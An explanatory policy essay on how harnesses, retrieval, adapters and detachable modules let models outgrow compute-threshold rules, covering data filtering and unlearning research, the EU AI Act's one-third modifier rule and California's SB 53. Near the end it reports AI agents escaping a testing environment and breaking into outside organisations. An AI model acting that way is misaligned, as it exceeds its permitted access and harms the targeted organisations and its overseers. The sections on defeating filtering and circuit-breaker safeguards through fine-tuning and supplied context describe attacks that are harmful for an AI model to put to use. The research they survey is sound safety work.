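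### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

If additions can be worth a tenfold increase in training compute, a threshold based on that compute may select the wrong models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her reasons include that they ignore improvements made at inference and that small models increasingly outperform large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

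The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train if the developer uses far more text. Better data and training methods also improve the weights themselves, so these comparisons are not evidence about additions to a frozen model. Her point about inference does concern such additions, and the estimates by Davidson and colleagues support it.

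Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They argue that compute can work as a first filter even if it predicts risk only roughly, because the filter only has to identify models worth examining. The European Union similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks, without assuming that every large platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to fine-tune and extend the selected models as far as they can, so that the tests cover likely additions. Davidson and colleagues would also add a safety margin, because later additions may go beyond anything the evaluators tried. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten.

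These precautions help only with models above a compute threshold. The example model is below both thresholds, so nobody would have to test it, with or without a harness. A regulator could lower the threshold to allow for additions. If additions typically improved a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, the threshold would have to be 10^24 FLOP to cover systems as capable as a plain model trained with 10^25. That would also cover many of the smaller developers that thresholds are meant to exempt.

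The two sides are closer than they appear. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year with the models released, combined with other measures of risk, and Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. In 2026, Ansari described a common position in the literature that thresholds are useful for a first selection but not sufficient alone. The two sides still disagree about how many dangerous systems a first selection by compute would miss. If additions help every model equally, the models with the most training compute will still be the most capable, and regulators will at least examine the right ones first. If additions help weaker models more, selecting by compute will miss more of the dangerous systems.

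### Whether the base model sets the limit

Some evidence suggests that gains shrink as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, reports that GPT-4o's scores on programming tasks ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent across different harnesses, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. High scores leave less room to improve, but this does not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's odds of solving a task were twice as high with the best harness than with the worst, while the odds for the Opus models were only about a quarter higher, and some of that increase may reflect differences between the two Opus models.

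Other evidence suggests that gains grow as models become more capable. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a harness that supplied worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5. That test had only 15 tasks per model and harness, so a few chance results could explain the wider gap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute threatens thresholds based on training compute, but that a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute.

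In most comparisons, the model affects scores more than the harness does. In one benchmark that Liu and Han cite, scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness, and by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites a finding that changing the model within one harness doubled or tripled the share of tasks solved. Gundlach and colleagues find the opposite, that harnesses explain more of the variation in scores than models do, but they first adjust for price. Stronger models tend to cost more, so this adjustment probably removes part of the models' effect.

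Whether an addition helps strong or weak models more seems to depend on how much of the task the addition does itself. Retrieved passages, worked examples and long loops of actions help only a model that can use them, which is why the weak Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU however many passages they could retrieve from. Program code that solves part of a task can help a weak model most, because the model no longer has to solve that part.

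*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such code can improve a model's test scores. The researchers asked stronger models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7, to write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini. The tests consisted of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The stronger models could practise on 195 labelled questions, and the researchers then ran each harness on a set of 3,900. The best one raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49 to 91 per cent without changing the model's weights. Gemini-3.5-flash, which was better at the tests to begin with, gained less. Most of the improvement came from code that sorted questions by type, worked out parts of the answer and enforced the right format. On one of the four tests, the best harnesses reduced the questions to fixed rules.

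Such a harness is narrow, and this one still failed most often on the hardest questions, such as those about what one character thinks another believes. But when a stronger model can turn a task into code, the weaker model's training compute is a poor guide to what the system can do. The stronger model's training made the harness possible, but that compute isn't counted in the weaker model's total.

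## Knowledge kept out of the weights and supplied from outside

A developer can also leave knowledge out of the weights on purpose. For an open-weight model, this offers more lasting protection than training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. But an external component can supply the missing knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

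In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach for biological knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm, using papers and test questions on related but relatively harmless biology as a stand-in. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the documents in the training text.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms and keeps the documents that contain fewer than two of them, which make up more than 90 per cent of the collection. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents selects which of the rest to remove. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document that contains two or more of the terms. The weak version uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training.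 Running both stages throughout training added only 0.83 per cent to the training compute.

Scores are percentages, and guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. In the separate-answers test, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
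| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

General ability barely changed. The filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately, but 9 to 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin may come from clues in the wording. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers had dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

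Fine-tuning the filtered models on 24,453 papers about the topics the filter targets raised their biology scores, but after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens the scores were still below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of them, circuit breaking, trains adapters that scramble the model's hidden states when text on a forbidden topic appears. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles made it stop working, though the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

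The protection is still modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which by the usual formula is 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the compute used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute, since creating the stand-in papers and tests cost other researchers more than $200,000.

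Later experiments made the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a model equivalent to one trained with about 1/30 of the compute, and both gaps widened as the models grew. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that trained the model to predict medical text badly. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach the unfiltered model's level as a model trained with filtering alone.

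### When the missing information is in the prompt

Fine-tuning is an attempt to put the knowledge back into the weights, but a user may not need to do that. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of papers in the stand-in set. The filtered models scored near chance without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the right summary was in the prompt. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the research group behind the project, compares this test to text retrieval that always finds the right passage.

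The result follows from how language models learn. A filter can remove the documents on one topic, but the model learns from nearly all its training text how to use information in a passage. To predict the next word of a long text, it has to use names, definitions and events from earlier in that text. When a prompt contains the answer, attention carries the relevant information from the passage into the hidden states for the question, so the answer does not have to be in the weights. MeMo's main models rely on the same ability when they use their memory's replies.

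Supplying the knowledge in the prompt also takes far less compute than fine-tuning, and it requires no access to the weights. A 6.9-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP to read a 300-token summary, or one three-millionth of the compute for the fine-tuning attack.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that this problem has no solution inside the weights. Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model after training. Exact unlearning produces a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the material. If M is the original model and M′ the model after unlearning, their claim is that a suitable context can restore the original answers:

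M(question) ≈ M′(context + question)

Even exact unlearning can only produce a model equivalent to one that was never trained on the material. Such a model can still use the material when it appears in the prompt, so a better unlearning method would not prevent this.

Shumailov and colleagues go further and argue that a user may need to supply only a definition. Suppose a model represents a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a developer removes everything about tigers. A user can describe a big, striped cat under another name, and the model can reason about it using what it has learned about cats, size and stripes. Removing stripes as well would damage its answers about zebras. The paper does not test how well this works on difficult subjects. *Deep Ignorance* does not test it either, because the passages in its test contained the answers.

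That test also doesn't show how much a filtered model would help someone who wanted to do harm. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a passage with a search tool can read it without a model. A model would add more by combining many passages or applying them to a new problem. Missing background knowledge could matter more for those tasks, just as retrieval helped much less with graduate-level science than with factual questions. Even on the easy questions, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, and EleutherAI suggests that the best results may require knowledge in both the weights and the prompt. Filtering may therefore still reduce how much a model can help someone who gives it the documents, but nobody has measured by how much.

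Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model closed part of the gap, because the combined model answered badly even when given the right summary. But an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model first and then supply the summary, and none of the defences withstood this combination.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into and comes out of a model. Filtering works only while the model stays on the provider's servers, and even then a user may split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless.

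A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, on alignment methods as tools for censorship, warns that governments or companies could use data filtering to suppress unwanted facts and viewpoints. The same gap limits this kind of censorship because, as the paper notes, a model can still produce the missing information if someone trains it to or supplies the information as context.

### A model that looks facts up

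In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) move individual facts into a database and train a model to look them up, rather than discarding documents as filtering does.

Each database entry has three parts, such as "Napoleon", "birth date" and "15 August 1769". OpenAI's GPT-4o marked such facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model trained on these examples marked the rest of a 3-billion-token collection of Wikipedia text, which produced 54.6 million entries. In the new training text, the words "Napoleon was born on" are followed by a request for his birth date, then the value from the database, then the rest of the original sentence.

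Training uses the ordinary prediction error with one change:

error = −Σ m × log p(next token)

Here m is 0 for the value the database returns and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. Training therefore does not teach the model to predict the returned date. It does improve the request and the sentence after the lookup, where the model only has to copy the date. At run time, the model writes a request, and a program finds the closest matching entry and inserts its value. If no entry matches closely enough, the lookup fails.

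The table compares the largest model, which had 382 million parameters, with the same design trained in the normal way and with a much larger model. The first test measures the share of facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests short factual completions, and PopQA tests knowledge of little-known people and things. Scores are in per cent.

| Model | Biographies | T-REx | PopQA |
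|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Lookup model, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Same, with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the model came close to a model 18 times its size on two tests and beat it on the third. It did about as well as the normally trained model on general language tests.

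Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion, using a 1-billion-parameter model and questions about 200 invented authors. They deleted the database entries for 5 per cent of the material. A statistical test could then no longer distinguish the model's answers about those authors from those of a model that had never trained on them. The model's other answers did not get worse, whereas a leading method that unlearns by changing the weights also damaged answers about authors the model was supposed to remember.

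Deleting an entry may work less well for real facts. The invented authors were an easy case because nothing about them appears in other texts, while facts about a real person can also occur in sentences that the marking program missed. On biographies, the lookup model scored 12.8 per cent without its database and a normally trained model scored 14.0, so the lookup model's weights seem to hold almost as many of these facts. On T-REx, it scored about three-quarters as high as the normal model, though some answers may be guessable from the wording. The normal model, which never had a database, is a better comparison than the lookup model with its database, which Zhao and colleagues use. They treat the drop in scores without the database as a sign that the facts are stored outside the model, though they acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

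The design has other drawbacks. Every lookup adds tokens, and an imprecise match can return the wrong fact. The database also holds only facts that fit the three-part form, which leaves out most explanations and procedures. Many safety concerns are about that kind of know-how, so even a perfect version would cover only part of what a developer might want to keep out of the weights.

### Detachable modules

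A lookup model has to be trained from scratch. In *Knowledge Offloading*, Galliamov, Choenni and Titov (2026) instead start with a trained model and try to move specialist knowledge out of it. Their method, KOFF, splits the model into a shared core and a set of modules, one for each subject or language. A small classifier selects which module to attach based on the input.

KOFF learns which parts of the model to remove while it trains the modules to make up for the loss. Each module contains a LoRA adapter and a set of trained keys and values, which the attention step reads as if they came from earlier text. For one layer, the calculation is:

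output = z × (W × input + A × input)

W holds the original frozen weights, A is the adapter for the current subject, and z is a list of ones and zeros that switches channels on or off. The training objective is to match the original model's predictions, with a penalty for keeping too many channels in the core. If a module can restore what a channel did, the core can lose that channel. After training, a program deletes the channels marked zero in z. The remaining original weights keep their values, but the core is a smaller file than the original model.

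In the main experiment, the researchers removed 12 per cent of all parameters and trained modules for six subjects on Wikipedia articles. They also pruned each model without giving it modules. The table gives scores on MMLU, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Pruned without modules | KOFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 56.0 | 24.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 64.4 | 32.9 | 61.0 |
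| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 66.7 | 40.8 | 60.3 |

KOFF lost between 3 and 6 points, far less than pruning alone. At 20 per cent, quality fell sharply and the modules no longer made up for it. Splitting the models by language also damaged general knowledge more, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell to 41.5 per cent on MMLU.

Galliamov and colleagues suggest that a provider could reserve a sensitive module for trusted users, but they did not test this, and their language experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would work. On French text, perplexity was 4.8 with the French module, between 5.3 and 5.6 with any of the other five, and 8.0 with the complete original model. The modules had clearly specialised, but even without the French one, a user's model would still have predicted these texts better than the original did. This may be partly because all six modules had trained on texts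 from the same online library. Even so, a module that improves a system's performance on a subject does not necessarily contain all of the system's ability in that subject.

Separation works better when developers plan it before training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built small modules into a model from the start. Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared weights only some of the time. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language a module each in an 800-million-parameter model. Switching a module off weakened the model on that subject about as much as filtering would have. One training run therefore produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. The modular model also resisted fine-tuning about as well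 as a filtered one, but the test used only about 500,000 tokens, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

### What the owner of a store can control

O'Brien and colleagues think providers could use the weakness they found to control access to sensitive research. A provider could train a model on filtered data, keep it on its own servers and connect it to a database of that research only when a trusted user logs in. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous customer would then use the same weights, but only the researcher would have access to the database. If the provider stopped trusting the researcher, it could remove their access without retraining the model.

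Keeping knowledge in a database also makes its use easier to trace. When a model answers from its weights, it is hard to tell which training documents contributed. A database lookup is a separate request, so a program can record it along with the user who caused it and the entry it returned. Zhao and colleagues point out that requests for facts outside the database fail in a way an operator can detect. A log of KOFF's modules would be less informative, because it would contain only the subject the classifier had picked.

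The owner has to protect the store as well as the model. One of KOFF's modules for a 3-billion-parameter model has about 180 million parameters, or 360 megabytes at two bytes each. Someone who already had the core could copy that file and use the module without permission. A security rule that applies only to the main weight file would not cover this theft, even though the module may contain the knowledge the developer most wanted to protect. A compute threshold would not distinguish the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* from the unfiltered one, because all took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

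Restricting access to a document store is more effective when its contents are hard to get elsewhere. If the papers are on the public web, a user whom the provider turns away can download them and paste them into any capable model, including one trained on filtered data. The user then loses some time and the convenience of a well-organised collection. The restriction is much more effective when the owner has the only copy, as with unpublished laboratory results or some government data.

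## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

The owner of a model or a document store can decide who may combine the two, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places legal duties on the companies involved. The Act has one set of rules for models and another for products built from them, so a company's duties depend largely on whether an added component changes the model or only the product around it.

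### Models and systems

The Act treats a model as one part of an AI system. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, states that a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its answers to common questions that an agent usually contains a general-purpose model and that its interface makes it a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to it.

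Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter example model releases it in Europe, and another company connects it to a document search and sells the combined system. The developer is the provider of the model, and the other company is the provider of the system. A business that buys the system for its staff is a deployer, which has fewer duties.

The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition contains no number, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly this much compute. However, a model trained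 with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can be if its abilities are unusually broad.

The consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised the threshold to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from non-commercial groups that had trained them only for research. Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines came out, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

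Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of widespread harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after training passes that figure or the provider learns that it will. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

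Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to supply the documentation. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The example model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is general-purpose but below the threshold for systemic risk, so the model rules do not require anyone to test it for dangerous abilities.

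### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model is a downstream modifier. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties. According to the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of a significant change is again an amount of compute:

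compute used for the modification > training compute of the original model / 3

For the example model, the trigger is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach it, a company would have to fine-tune all the weights on five trillion tokens. Typical fine-tuning uses only about 1 per cent of the original training compute.

The Commission made the trigger relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. With a fixed trigger, a company modifying a large model would reach it with less data than a company modifying a small one.

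A modifier may not know how much compute went into the original model, especially if that model is available only through an API. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP:

| Original model | Trigger for the modifier, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Example model, training compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk, training compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 |
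| Systemic risk, trained with 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Systemic risk, training compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Fine-tuning the example model with 1 per cent of its original training compute takes 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is far below the trigger for a company that knows how much compute the original training used, but almost twice the trigger for a company that does not. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, because anyone who knows the number of parameters and training tokens can estimate the compute with the usual formula, which the guidelines include.

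If the original model had no systemic risk, a modifier that passes the trigger has to document only its own changes and the data it used. Even a very large modification of the example model would therefore require documentation but not safety tests, unless it took the total training compute past 10^25 FLOP. If the original model did have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

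The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later versions with new names. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and add any further training compute to the model's total. If the developer of the example model used more than 3.7 × 10^24 additional FLOP to train it, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP and the systemic-risk duties would apply.

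Treating all these versions as one model can also delay a provider's duties. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission acknowledges that this grace period may cover new releases based on an older training run.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, it is not obvious whether the customer or the provider has modified the model. The guidelines leave this to be decided case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

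### Which compute counts

An annex to the guidelines defines training compute for a model without systemic risk as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". To check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, a provider has to use a broader measure that generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discards. The measure excludes tests of the finished model, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one.

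The guidelines do not discuss retrieval memories, adapters or harnesses. They mention tool use only once, in a list of facts that a provider can submit when it contests a classification. Whether a component modifies the model therefore depends on how one interprets the definitions.

The compute used to build a retrieval index almost certainly does not count towards the one-third trigger, because building the index changes no parameter of the main model. The index is part of the system, like the user interface. A harness is also part of the system, even if it rewrites its own code, because it runs the model without training it.

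MeMo stores documents in a second language model, the memory model, and trains only that model. A company that fine-tuned an existing model to serve as the memory would be a modifier of that model, not the main one. Preparing one of MeMo's test collections took at most 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 5 per cent of the lowest fallback trigger.

An image mapping is harder to classify. Training updates only the mapping's own parameters. If "the model" means the original weights, the mapping is a system component and the compute used to train it does not count. But the mapping and the language model can answer questions about a photograph only when used together, so one could regard them as a single, modified model. The Commission says it understands "model" broadly, which favours counting the mapping as part of the model, although it wrote this about successive versions from one provider. The same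 question applies to adapters until someone merges them into the weights, which clearly modifies the model.

### The example model

For the example model, the classification makes no practical difference because the amounts are so small. The table assumes that all the compute spent on building each component counts:

| Addition | Compute in FLOP | Share of the trigger | Share of the fallback trigger |
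|---|---|---|---|
| Search index for a trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^20 | 0.010% | 0.7% |
| Image mapping | 1.0 × 10^20 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| Index and mapping together | 3.2 × 10^20 | 0.015% | 1.0% |
| Adapter trained on a billion tokens | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.013% | 0.8% |
| Hand-written harness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index and the mapping would let the system search a trillion tokens of text and answer questions about photographs, yet a company could build both more than 6,000 times before reaching the one-third threshold.

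### Why the trigger is so high

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. In its answers about the guidelines, it says most fine-tuning and minor changes should not make a developer a provider, so that companies can build on existing models without an excessive burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it calls the rule forward-looking. There is a good case for exempting developers who make small modifications. If a firm trains an adapter on its own invoices, a summary of the training data would take work to write, and the public would learn almost nothing from it.

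The Commission also expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data. This is a good reason to treat large modifications as significant, but it does not show that smaller ones are insignificant. Fine-tuning that takes little compute can remove a model's safeguards, and Toolformer learned to use tools through fine-tuning that took about 0.1 per cent of the original training compute.

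Critics also worry about verification. In an open letter to EU leaders, three policy organisations and several researchers and politicians point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This would take more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

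A lower trigger would not solve the problem. To cover the index and the mapping, the Commission would have to lower it from 33 per cent of the original training compute to 0.005 per cent. Typical fine-tuning would then use 200 times the trigger amount, while a hand-written harness would still not count because it involves no training.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so it could in theory decide that a modification below the one-third compute threshold had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. This seems unlikely, since its published answers describe passing the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. Even then, the rule would apply only to changes to the model, and would not cover a search index or a harness, however much they added to the system.

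### Duties that do not depend on added compute

Other parts of the Act can still apply to a system with added components:

| Rules | What they depend on | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Designation for systemic risk | The model's capabilities or impact | The model's provider |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Whether the model has systemic risk | The model's provider |
| High-risk rules | What the system is for | The system's provider, and to a lesser extent its deployer |
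| Transparency rules | Contact with people or generated content | The system's provider or deployer, depending on the duty |

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, and the Commission says these factors can be decisive. This power is the part of the model rules that comes closest to covering a model that is below the threshold but becomes dangerous in a harness.

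However, the Commission can designate only a model that matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact, and this standard rises as models improve. With a good harness, the example model might perform as well as a model trained with ten times the compute but used without one. But the most advanced models have harnesses too, and many of them took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Designation would also place the duties on the model's provider. If a customer built a dangerous harness around the example model, the provider would have to assess the risk, and the customer would have no new duties under the model rules.

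The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document prepared by independent experts, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers that follow it must test a model with tools and a harness like those they expect people to use, so that the tests do not underestimate what it can do, and must monitor the model after release. A provider that does not follow the Code must show that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

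These tests can cover external components that a provider foresees, such as its own coding harness or a popular public one, but not the lessons that a customer's agent saves after the tests. If the model is open-weight, the provider may never learn that such an agent exists.

The high-risk rules apply to the whole system, however much compute went into it. They cover AI in certain products, such as medical devices, and specific uses in eight areas that include employment and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must set up risk management, logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements.

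A substantial modification to an AI system can require a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Adding document search or new tools can qualify, even without further training of the model. A different company that makes such a change becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Commission expects providers of high-risk systems that change through use, such as an agent that saves lessons, to anticipate those changes in their risk management.

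Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not its capability. A company that connects the example model to a store of job applications to rank the candidates is providing a high-risk system. A company that gives the same model a harness for finding security flaws is probably not, even though its system could do more damage. Draft guidance from May 2026 would widen the category somewhat. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable would count as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses. The builder of a general office agent would have to exclude those uses or meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

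Most systems fall outside all of these categories. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements. An agent that deals with people must still disclose that it is an AI and, under guidelines adopted in July 2026, say on whose behalf it is acting.

### The 2026 amendments and the start of enforcement

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a harness to an older system could count as such a change, but only after that date. Mayer Brown lists no change to the compute thresholds, and the one-third rule is in the guidelines rather than the Act.

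The amendments also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, solely responsible for supervising systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. When a developer sells its own harness with its own model, the AI Office can examine the two together. When another company supplies the harness, a national authority will usually supervise the system, while the AI Office remains responsible for the model.

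The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model, order it to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

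The first major test of these powers concerns agents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three other organisations. The AI Office's requests cover security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The Office can therefore ask what a systemic-risk model does with tools, even though a model's place in that class depends mainly on training compute.

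It is less clear whether the Act covers these incidents because they happened during testing, and lawyers argue that its exemption for research applies. The Commission has nevertheless continued to investigate. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

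## American compute thresholds and proposed limits on the pace of development

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places duties on developers that train very large models. It does not define the key terms for later changes to those models, and it has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for modified models. How the law applies to a new memory or harness therefore depends on how one reads the undefined terms.

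### What counts towards 10^26 FLOP

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data and designed for general use. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

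SB 53 does not define a material modification. A harness arguably qualifies, because the law defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and a model and its harness together fit that description. The argument against is stronger. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and the items here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change the weights. The clause also counts computing power used for training, and a hand-written harness needs none.

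Both readings give the same result for the 70-billion-parameter example model. Training it took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would have to add about 9.4 × 10^25 to reach the threshold. Even if indexing counted, the developer would have to build more than 400,000 search indexes of a trillion tokens each. The clause also refers to modifications that "the developer" applies, so a customer's additions probably do not count towards the original developer's total.

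### When a model is substantially modified

A different test applies to models already above the threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes information such as the model's intended uses, its languages and the kinds of output it can produce. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

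SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it decides whether a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The law does not tie this decision to compute or to the weights. One developer could therefore promise a new report whenever a memory or a set of tools makes the model much better at a dangerous task, while another could promise one only after further training. Both would comply if they followed their own frameworks and made no materially false statements about them. A frontier developer with less revenue must also publish transparency reports but not a framework, so outsiders may never learn what criterion it uses.

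An outside company that adds a memory or harness to someone else's frontier model has no duties under these provisions, because it has done no training. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. Fine-tuning is less clear. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the result is arguably a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. However, the definition of a developer refers to computing power that the person has used, and the company used only a small fraction of the total.

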